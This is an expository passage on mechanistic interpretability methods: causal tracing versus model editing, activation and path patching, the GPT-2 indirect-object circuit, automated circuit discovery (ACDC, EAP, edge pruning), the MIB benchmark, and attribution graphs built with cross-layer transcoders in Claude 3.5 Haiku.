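Many of the facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that editing methods normally change, but edits to the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

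The result calls for some caution because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results from tasks and methods with more room for failure. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, each with four editing methods. Across all conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points. The positive relationship was clearest for the noisy prompts, the task most similar to causal tracing.

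These results refute the assumption that tracing can be used to choose which layer to edit. They also undermine a common check on localisation, in which researchers edit the component they have found and treat the expected change in behaviour as confirmation. If edits at many other layers work just as well, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

The tracing result still holds. Restoring certain activations brought back the correct answer, so those activations carried information that the model could use in that run. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that an edit, which changes weights, may override that information from another layer. They still credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token. They did not find that edits fail at the places tracing identifies, so their results are compatible with a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues.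 According to *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), that study shows that edits guided by tracing can rival fine-tuning.

### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Their response may then show more about the effects of the intervention than about how the model normally works.

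Zhang and Nanda looked for this problem in the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When they swapped the names, the attention pattern stayed the same with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). The noise removed the information about which name was correct, but it also disrupted the heads that use this information.

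The disruption affected the patching results. An earlier group of heads normally steers the name movers towards the right name. Restoring that group recovered the whole logit difference when the names had been swapped (a fraction of 1.04), but only about half of it when noise had been added (0.49). Another head, which helps with the task on ordinary prompts, appeared to be harmful under noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. The evidence is still a good reason to use a second natural prompt instead of noise wherever a suitable one exists.

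Using activations from natural prompts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is normal by itself, but patching it into a run on a prompt about the Colosseum may create a combination of activations that no prompt would produce. Replacing more components can make these combinations more unusual.

### Several components at once

Patching components one at a time can miss those that matter only together, but there are far too many combinations to test. One shortcut, top-k selection, is to take the components with the largest individual effects. Greedy selection instead repeatedly adds whichever component most increases the joint effect.

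Yan and colleagues replace the search with gradient descent. They give each component i a number mᵢ between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the replacement value it receives:

new activation = (1 − mᵢ) × (value calculated in this run) + mᵢ × (value from the other prompt)

Each component has a number that starts at 0.5. The algorithm adjusts these numbers to increase the effect on the output, while a penalty that grows during training pushes them towards 0 or 1 and limits how many components are selected. The algorithm then selects every component whose number is above 0.5.

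On a gender-bias dataset with GPT-2 medium, the 10 percent of heads that the method chose had a joint effect of 0.203, compared with 0.208 for greedy selection and 0.191 for top-k. The method took 1.6 minutes, while greedy selection took almost six hours. It also beat top-k in nearly every other comparison on attention heads. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B on the same dataset, where, with 10 percent of the heads, top-k scored 0.450 and the new method 0.366. When top-k included more heads in that model, its score fell steadily to 0.366, so some heads with large individual effects must have counteracted one another.

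How much components interact depends on their type. Yan and colleagues replaced pairs of components in GPT-2 small and compared each pair's joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. For attention heads, the difference was at most about 0.005, compared with a joint effect of about 0.11 for a well-chosen tenth of the heads. This fits the near-independence that Vig and colleagues had found. For MLP layers, tested on a different dataset, the difference ranged from about −37 to 11, and Vig and colleagues measured a total effect of about 112 from changing the prompt on that dataset. Adding up single-component results is therefore much riskier for MLP layers than for attention heads.

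The method looks for the set with the largest effect, which may not be the set that produces the model's behaviour in an ordinary run. When Yan and colleagues selected neurons in GPT-2 medium, the effect grew almost exponentially with the number of neurons, on a plot whose axis extends to ten billion. Vig and colleagues had measured a total effect of only about 116 for the same model and dataset by changing the word in the prompt, so the selected neurons cannot only be passing on the effect of that word. The search may have left out neurons that normally counteract the selected ones, or it may have found combinations of activations that no real prompt produces. In either case, the joint effect is a poor measure of how much those neurons contribute to the model's usual bias.

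## Path patching and circuits

Patching an attention head changes the input to every later layer, so it does not show which other components the head acts through. To test a single link, a researcher has to change only what one component receives from another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to do this.

### Changing one connection

The technique needs an original prompt, a new prompt, a sender (such as an attention head h) and a receiver r in a later layer. The researcher then does the following:

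1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Start another run on the original prompt. Set h to its value from the new prompt, and hold every other attention head at its value from the original prompt.
3. Let the MLP layers recalculate, and record the value that r would now have.
4. Run the original prompt again, changing only r, which gets the recorded value. Everything after r runs as usual.
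5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered run.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 prevents h from influencing r through them. For example, if h also affects a head p, and r reads from p, that effect no longer reaches r. In step 4, h is back at its original value, so components other than r receive nothing new from it. However, a "direct" connection in this method can still run through the MLP layers.

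For example, suppose h is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the new one, p copies h, r is h + p, and the output is h + r. On the original prompt, the output is 1 + 2 = 3. Ordinary patching of h reduces the output to 0. Path patching from h to r leaves p at 1 and lowers r from 2 to 1, so the output falls from 3 to 2. The direct connection from h to r therefore carries one third of h's effect. The rest goes directly from h to the output or through p.

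### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on 99.3 percent of such sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The new prompts, which supplied the patched activations, used three unrelated names in the same sentences, so the grammar stayed the same but no name was repeated.

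Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. The heads with the largest direct effect on the logits included the three name movers. These heads act at the final token, "to", and attend mainly to the indirect object. To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

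The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head's attention depends on a query, calculated at the position that receives information, and on keys, calculated at the positions the head could draw information from. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John). Patching these connections made the name movers attend more to "John".

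The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John", the position of the first "John", or both. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences where one or both signals differed. The results roughly followed the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

In the formula, position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reverse, and name is 1 for the original, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reverse. Position matters more than name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

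Further path patching traced the position signal to heads that act at the second "John". When the researchers altered only the position signal in these heads' outputs, the logit difference fell by at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions produced less than 8 percent of that fall. The main chain is therefore:

| Heads | Act at | Attend to | Pass on |
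|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | First "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Position of the first "John" |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | "to" | Second "John" | Position and name of "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", to the output |

The full circuit has 26 heads, including the negative name movers and eight backup heads that copy the name if the name movers are ablated.

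### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. They measured faithfulness by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference. They left the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The score therefore shows that the heads outside the circuit add little, but not that the 26 heads inside it could do the task alone.

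A circuit can be faithful and still leave out a cause. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them will look perfect. The completeness test looks for such omissions by removing the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the route that the circuit includes, removing K makes the circuit fail, while the model still succeeds by the other route. The gap between circuit and model was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst set, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. Something outside the circuit must account for much of the model's performance when those heads are missing.

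The minimality test checks that the circuit has no unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head along with K changes the circuit's performance compared with removing K alone. For every head, this change was at least 1 percent of the original logit difference.

The three criteria can favour different circuits, so choosing by faithfulness alone can select a less complete explanation. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a smaller faithfulness gap than the full circuit (0.1 versus 0.46), but it did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

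Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to correctly predict an error. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it wrongly choose "John" more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model predicted "John" over "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the figure to 0.4 percent. They concede that one could have found these examples without the circuit, but the result is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on altering any activations.

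### Several links at once

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths that are supposed to matter, feeds the original prompt to those and feeds a different prompt to all the others. If the list is right, the output should not change. To make this possible, they rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. A two-layer network f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x has four paths, so it becomes

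f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

and each x can now come from a different prompt.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction heads in a small two-layer model. These heads continue a repeated sequence, so that after "Nathan" has appeared once, a later "N" leads to "athan". In the standard explanation, an induction head's query depends on the current token, its key on the output of a previous token head, and its value on the token to copy. The claim about the query accounted for 48.7 percent of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions, the claim about the key for 53.3 percent, and the claim about the value for 64.1 percent. When the researchers tested all three claims together, the figure fell to 28.2 percent.

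Each separate test had left the head's other two inputs intact, which hid how much the whole explanation was missing. The researchers raised the score to 73.5 percent by adding paths. Some of these paths included several recent tokens instead of one. Others reflected a different behaviour of one head, which raised the probability of words that had already appeared, regardless of what came before them.

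### Automated search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It begins with the full graph of the model and moves from the output towards the input. At each component, it tries replacing the signal on each incoming edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge permanently if

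KL(model, circuit without the edge) − KL(model, circuit) < τ

KL divergence measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. But the algorithm can miss components that work against the correct answer. It missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds.

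The order in which ACDC tests edges can also matter. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, ACDC will remove whichever it tests first and keep the other. The resulting circuit works, but it doesn't show that the removed edge would also have been enough.

ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it tests. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects of all edges from one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass:

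effect(u → v) ≈ (z_u,corrupted − z_u,clean) · ∂m/∂x_v

Here z_u is the output of component u, x_v is the input to component v, and m is the output measure. The gradient comes from the clean run. This method is called edge attribution patching (EAP). In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on average.

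Like gradient times input, this is only a first-order estimate. Suppose the output is x², and x is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 1 − 9 = −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is (1 − 3) × 6 = −12. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction that accounts for how the gradient changes. In this example the correction is +4, which makes the estimate exact.

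EAP-IG instead borrows from integrated gradients and averages the gradient over n steps between the corrupted and clean prompts:

effect(u → v) ≈ (z_u,corrupted − z_u,clean) · (1/n) Σₖ ∂m/∂x_v (at step k)

With five steps in the example, x takes the values 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3. The average gradient is 4.4 and the estimate is −8.8, much closer to −8. In a real network, the common version moves all the input embeddings along this line together, so even many steps do not give the exact effect of changing one edge.

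Another approach is to learn which edges to keep. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) assigns each edge an adjustable number, much as Yan and colleagues did for components, and rounds the numbers to 0 or 1 at the end. On four standard tasks, the method found more faithful circuits in GPT-2 small than earlier methods did, and it also worked on a model with 13 billion parameters.

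### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had tested these methods on different tasks with different measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit tests cover indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Circuit faithfulness is

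f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer.

The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1 percent of the edges, and summarises the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f over all sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better. If f were 0.5 for half the sizes and 1.5 for the rest, CPR would be 1 but CMD would be 0.5. CMD is more relevant to a causal explanation, which should reproduce the model's behaviour rather than improve on it.

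The latest published results come from a competition described by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Harder science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
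| EAP, second prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, second prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Stable-edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

EAP-IG, which averages the gradient, did much better than plain EAP on indirect objects in Qwen-2.5 but slightly worse on both Llama tasks shown here. The last row is a competition entry by Nikankin and colleagues. Some edges had positive EAP-IG scores on one sample of prompts and negative scores on another, so they filtered these out and chose among the rest with an optimisation method. This gave the best scores on indirect objects, but by far the worst score on multiple choice in Llama apart from the random baseline.

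The competition's tables omit ACDC but include CPR scores for patching each edge separately. On the indirect-object task, patching each edge scored 2.30 in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. In Qwen-2.5 it scored 1.21, compared with 1.63. So measuring each edge accurately does not guarantee the best circuit, probably because the edges interact. The highest CPR in GPT-2 was 2.43, from an average of four methods. Circuits that score that far above 1 do the task well but describe the full model poorly.

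The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit, so the edges themselves can be checked. On this model, the versions of EAP and EAP-IG had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking. The methods find real structure, but they make many mistakes even when there is a definite answer.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

The two EAP rows in the table show how much the type of ablation can matter. The benchmark tests every circuit with activations from a second prompt. In GPT-2, ranking the edges with mean ablation instead raised the distance from 0.03 to 0.29 on the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings by others. Miller and colleagues (2024) showed that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method and that a good average can hide failures on individual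 prompts. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that gradient-based scores vary widely between inputs and that circuits depend on the search settings.

Some of this variation is legitimate because, as with single components, different replacement values test for different things. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with sentences that ended in a number and a hyphen, which the model usually continued with another number. When they added noise to the input of one head, the probability of a number fell from 88.1 to 82.5 percent. When they instead patched in that head's input from a sentence with a different number, the probability was 88.0 percent. The head seems to help recognise that the token is a number without affecting which number follows, so it belongs in a circuit for the first behaviour but not the second.

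Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits can also differ when the behaviour stays the same. They used a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears, then A B C again, and the model has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran three ACDC searches for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits in total from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

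The circuits had different edges for different bands, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences are weak evidence that the models process rare and common tokens differently, because edges found only for one band also improved performance on the others. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, apparently because many subgraphs perform the same function and the search selected different ones each time.

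A method that could never detect different mechanisms would give the same result, so the researchers also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference in all six. The study could still have missed small effects or differences between features inside a component.

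The scores also depended on which connections the test kept. Many evaluations keep all outgoing connections from each selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of a circuit by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The 87 percent figure for the indirect-object circuit comes from a test of this kind, in which Wang and colleagues ablated heads and kept all connections among the remaining ones. It supports their choice of heads, while the evidence for the connections between those heads comes from separate path patching experiments.

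Finding an edge in a single search is therefore weak evidence that it belongs in a causal chain. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This removes edges found by chance, but it could also discard a real alternative route if different runs represent it with different edges.

### Linear chains from circuits

A circuit can contain thousands of overlapping paths, whereas an explanation usually follows one sequence. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, developed a way to extract such sequences, which they call skill paths, from GPT-2 small. It has three stages:

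1. Decomposition. They rewrite each layer as a sum of 29 parts, most of which represent one attention head, alone or followed by the MLP. The parts include correction terms, so the sum reproduces the layer exactly.
2. Pruning. For each text, they remove connections between parts one at a time, by zero ablation, as long as the model's top prediction stays the same.
3. Selection. They repeat the pruning on two altered texts, one without the skill in question and one with only the last token. They then look for paths that survive in the original text but in neither of the others.

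For induction, the original might be "Generate a question with a", where the model repeats "question". The score of a path is the share of texts in which it passes the third stage:

skill effect = (texts where the path survives only in the original) / (all texts)

If a path survives in 80 of 100 originals but also survives in at least one altered version for 30 of those 80, its score is 0.5. Chen and colleagues keep paths that score above a threshold.

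Chen and colleagues tested the result by removing paths from the pruned circuits. Removing 50 random paths left 46 to 62 percent of the original predictions intact, and removing 500 left 18 to 30 percent. Removing the skill paths left at most 8 percent, so these paths clearly matter to the pruned circuits. But without the paths for in-context learning (continuing a pattern set by examples in the prompt), the circuits also failed on texts that needed only information from the previous token. The researchers argue that complex skills include simpler ones, which would explain this. General damage would explain it too, since the pruning had already removed most of what the circuits could do without.

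The selection stage has another weakness. A path's score is how often it survives pruning, but pruning can discard one of two equivalent paths by chance. A path might therefore be missing from an altered text's circuit because pruning kept the equivalent one, rather than because the skill was absent.

Another competition entry on the benchmark, by Brunello and colleagues, directly measures the effect of each complete path from input to output. Its CMD on the indirect object task was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, so its success did not carry over to the second model.

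Chains can also consist of features. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trace one in Pythia-70M from "plural noun" through "plural subject" to "generate a plural verb". When they removed these features from the subject of a phrase like "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had less influence. They conclude that the model represents the singular mainly as the absence of a plural signal, so a chain for "is" may have no active feature where the chain for "are" has one. They also found features that respond to plural nouns but have no effect on the verb.

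### Putting a circuit into words

Most people would need the circuit explained in ordinary sentences. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) tries to generate such explanations automatically for the indirect-object task. Mahale patched each head in GPT-2 small on 50 prompts and selected the six with the largest effects, which added up to 61.4 percent of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A language model then wrote an explanation from the data. In a typical explanation, GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because head 9 in layer 9 gives Mary 66.5 percent of its attention and John only 7 percent.

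Mahale scored the heads behind these explanations for sufficiency, comprehensiveness (how far the logit difference falls when one ablates them) and F1, which combines the two:

| Heads | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by patching | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Chosen at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Mahale emphasises the improvement over choosing heads by attention. The comparison with random heads is more worrying, because the F1 scores are almost the same and ablating random heads did more damage. He attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup mechanisms, which is plausible for this circuit, but the explanation would still leave out much of what can produce the answer.

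The sufficiency score is also weaker evidence than it appears. Mahale adds up the six heads' separate contributions and divides the sum by the clean logit difference, without running the heads together as a circuit. The clean and corrupted runs differ by 6.89 logits, and 61.4 percent of that gap is about 4.2, more than the clean logit difference of 3.36. This may be why every prompt scored 100 percent.

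The generated explanations scored 99 percent for quality, compared with 60 percent for sentences from a fixed template. An explanation scores higher for features such as naming heads, giving percentages and mentioning both people, so it could get the top score and still be wrong about the cause. The example above describes only the last link in the causal chain. It omits the S-inhibition heads, although two of them are among the six, so it does not explain why the name mover attends to Mary.

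A fluent account can also contain a wrong causal link. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the same circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5. The description names the right main groups of heads, but says that the S-inhibition heads directly suppress the logit for "John". In the path patching experiments, they acted by changing where the name movers attend. The description also credits the work to Anthropic, though Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

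## Attribution graphs of single outputs

An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt, and most of its nodes are features. The indirect-object circuit, by contrast, is made up of attention heads and describes how GPT-2 small handles a whole family of sentences. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the method behind the Dallas example, which was developed on a small 18-layer research model and also applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

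### Replacing the MLP layers

The features of a sparse autoencoder show which concepts are active at a layer, but causes are hard to trace through them. Each feature usually spreads over many neurons, and every neuron in the next MLP layer responds nonlinearly to its total input. The effect of one feature on a later one therefore depends on which other features are active.

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP layer itself. It receives the layer's input and predicts the layer's output, using only a few active features at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later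 one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to 0. Training reduces the sum of the squared difference between predicted and actual MLP outputs and a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, and its error was 21.7 percent.

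Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the small model on prompts that the small model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely next token 50 percent of the time. That is low for a model meant to explain the original, partly because reconstruction errors compound from layer to layer.

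For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add the difference between the actual MLP outputs and the transcoder's predictions back in as constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the divisors the model uses to rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, because a badly trained transcoder would also produce it, with larger error nodes.

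### Edges and total influence

After this freezing, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The input to a feature, before the threshold, is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w is the amount by which the target's input rises per unit of that activation. The weight w covers every direct route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but no route through another feature. If a Texas feature has an activation of 5 and its weight to an Austin feature is 0.4, the edge is 2. If the Austin feature's other edges are 1.5 and −0.5, its total input is 3. This is gradient times input again, and it is exact here because the local replacement model is linear between features. Whether it holds in the original model is a separate question.

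In an attribution graph, edges run from tokens, features and error nodes to features and output logits. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the transcoder provides no information about where they come from.

Most features affect the answer through other features, so a direct edge to the logit understates their importance. To measure total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Let A be the matrix of these shares, with A_ts as the share of t's input that comes from s. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Adding up all two-step paths from s to t gives Σₘ A_tm A_ms, which is an entry of A². Three-step paths give A³, and so on, so the total is

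B = A + A² + A³ + …

The graph has no loops, so the powers become zero beyond the longest path. Multiplying out then cancels everything except the identity matrix I:

(I − A)(I + A + A² + …) = I

The second bracket is I + B, which means that

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a logit gets 0.6 of its input from feature f and 0.4 from feature g. Feature f gets half of its input from token 1 and half from an error node, and g gets all of its input from token 2.

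| Node | Path to the logit | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| f | Direct | 0.6 |
| g | Direct | 0.4 |
| Token 1 | Through f | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Error node | Through f | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Token 2 | Through g | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

The tokens account for 0.7 of the influence and the error node for 0.3. The graph's replacement score is therefore 0.7, since it measures the share of influence that runs from the tokens to the output entirely through features. A second measure, completeness, is the share of each node's immediate input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged across nodes with weights given by their influence. If the logit has a weight of 1, the completeness here is (1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1)/2 = 0.85. Completeness is less strict because an error node counts only against the nodes it feeds directly.

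Taking absolute values removes the sign of each effect. If a node receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, their shares are 0.56 and 0.44, although the second effect offsets most of the first. Multiplying along paths also assumes that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C through B, which is not always true in the original model.

### Pruning and labelling

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt that called for an acronym, the graph pruned at the default setting had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Raising the threshold to 95 percent increased these to 236 nodes and 0.87.

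The researchers then label the remaining features by hand, based on the texts that activate each feature, the tokens it promotes, and the features it connects to. They also merge features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. When the small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this answer, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode.

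Researchers need to group features because a single feature is often narrower than the concept of interest. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve test prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. The automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried did not produce all the groupings they needed, so the groups depend on human judgement, which can be wrong. Working only from example texts, they once thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was a feature for sums that end in 5.

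Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which kept them from adjusting the labels to fit the results. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are selected successes, so they show that a mechanism can occur but not how common it is.

### The Dallas graph

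The graph for the Dallas prompt adds two groups of features to the two-step account. The features for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas features both activate the second group, "say Austin", which raises the logit for "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested these links in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model output something other than a capital. The two branches can therefore be disrupted separately, as the graph predicts.

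For the swap that produced "Sacramento", Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from a run on the same question about Oakland. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed stronger activations. They suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into the mechanism for state capitals.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a better test of the labels because researchers can run every problem in a chosen range. Ameisen and colleagues recorded the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. This showed which of these prompts activate each feature.

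The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has parallel routes. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of final digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and one leads to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the routes favour 95.

Features for particular pairs of digits are necessary for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution p(x) from the first number plus a contribution q(y) from the second. Suppose that a feature detects the sum 5, so it is active on both 1+4 and 2+3. Rearranging the terms gives

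[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. A feature of this kind cannot detect a sum in one step, so the transcoder needs an intermediate step.

The interventions flipped the sign of one group's activations at a time. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" weakened the whole final-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, which is the result of keeping the tens digit and taking the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The separation of the two routes is better supported,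 since suppressing the size features did not affect the final-digit route.

### How far the interventions confirm a graph

Some of this agreement results from how the researchers intervene. They change a feature's contributions over a range of layers, fix the MLP outputs within that range, and keep the attention patterns frozen. A direct effect on another feature then comes from the same weights that produced the edge, so it is almost certain to match the graph. If the graph shows that A raises B, B raises C, and C raises a token, then suppressing A will lower B whether or not the graph is right about the rest. The effects on C and the token are more informative, so the changed answers, such as "Sacramento" and 98, are better evidence than the changes in neighbouring features.

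The interventions are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually alter several features at once and use the range of layers with the greatest effect. They often have to set features to negative values, because setting them to 0 changes the output too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

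In another case, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened their evidence with a control for location. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before the second line. They suppressed these features and activated one for "green" instead, intervening at one token at a time. Only the intervention at the line break affected the last word. Arbitrary damage from the intervention would probably not have been so specific to one position. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

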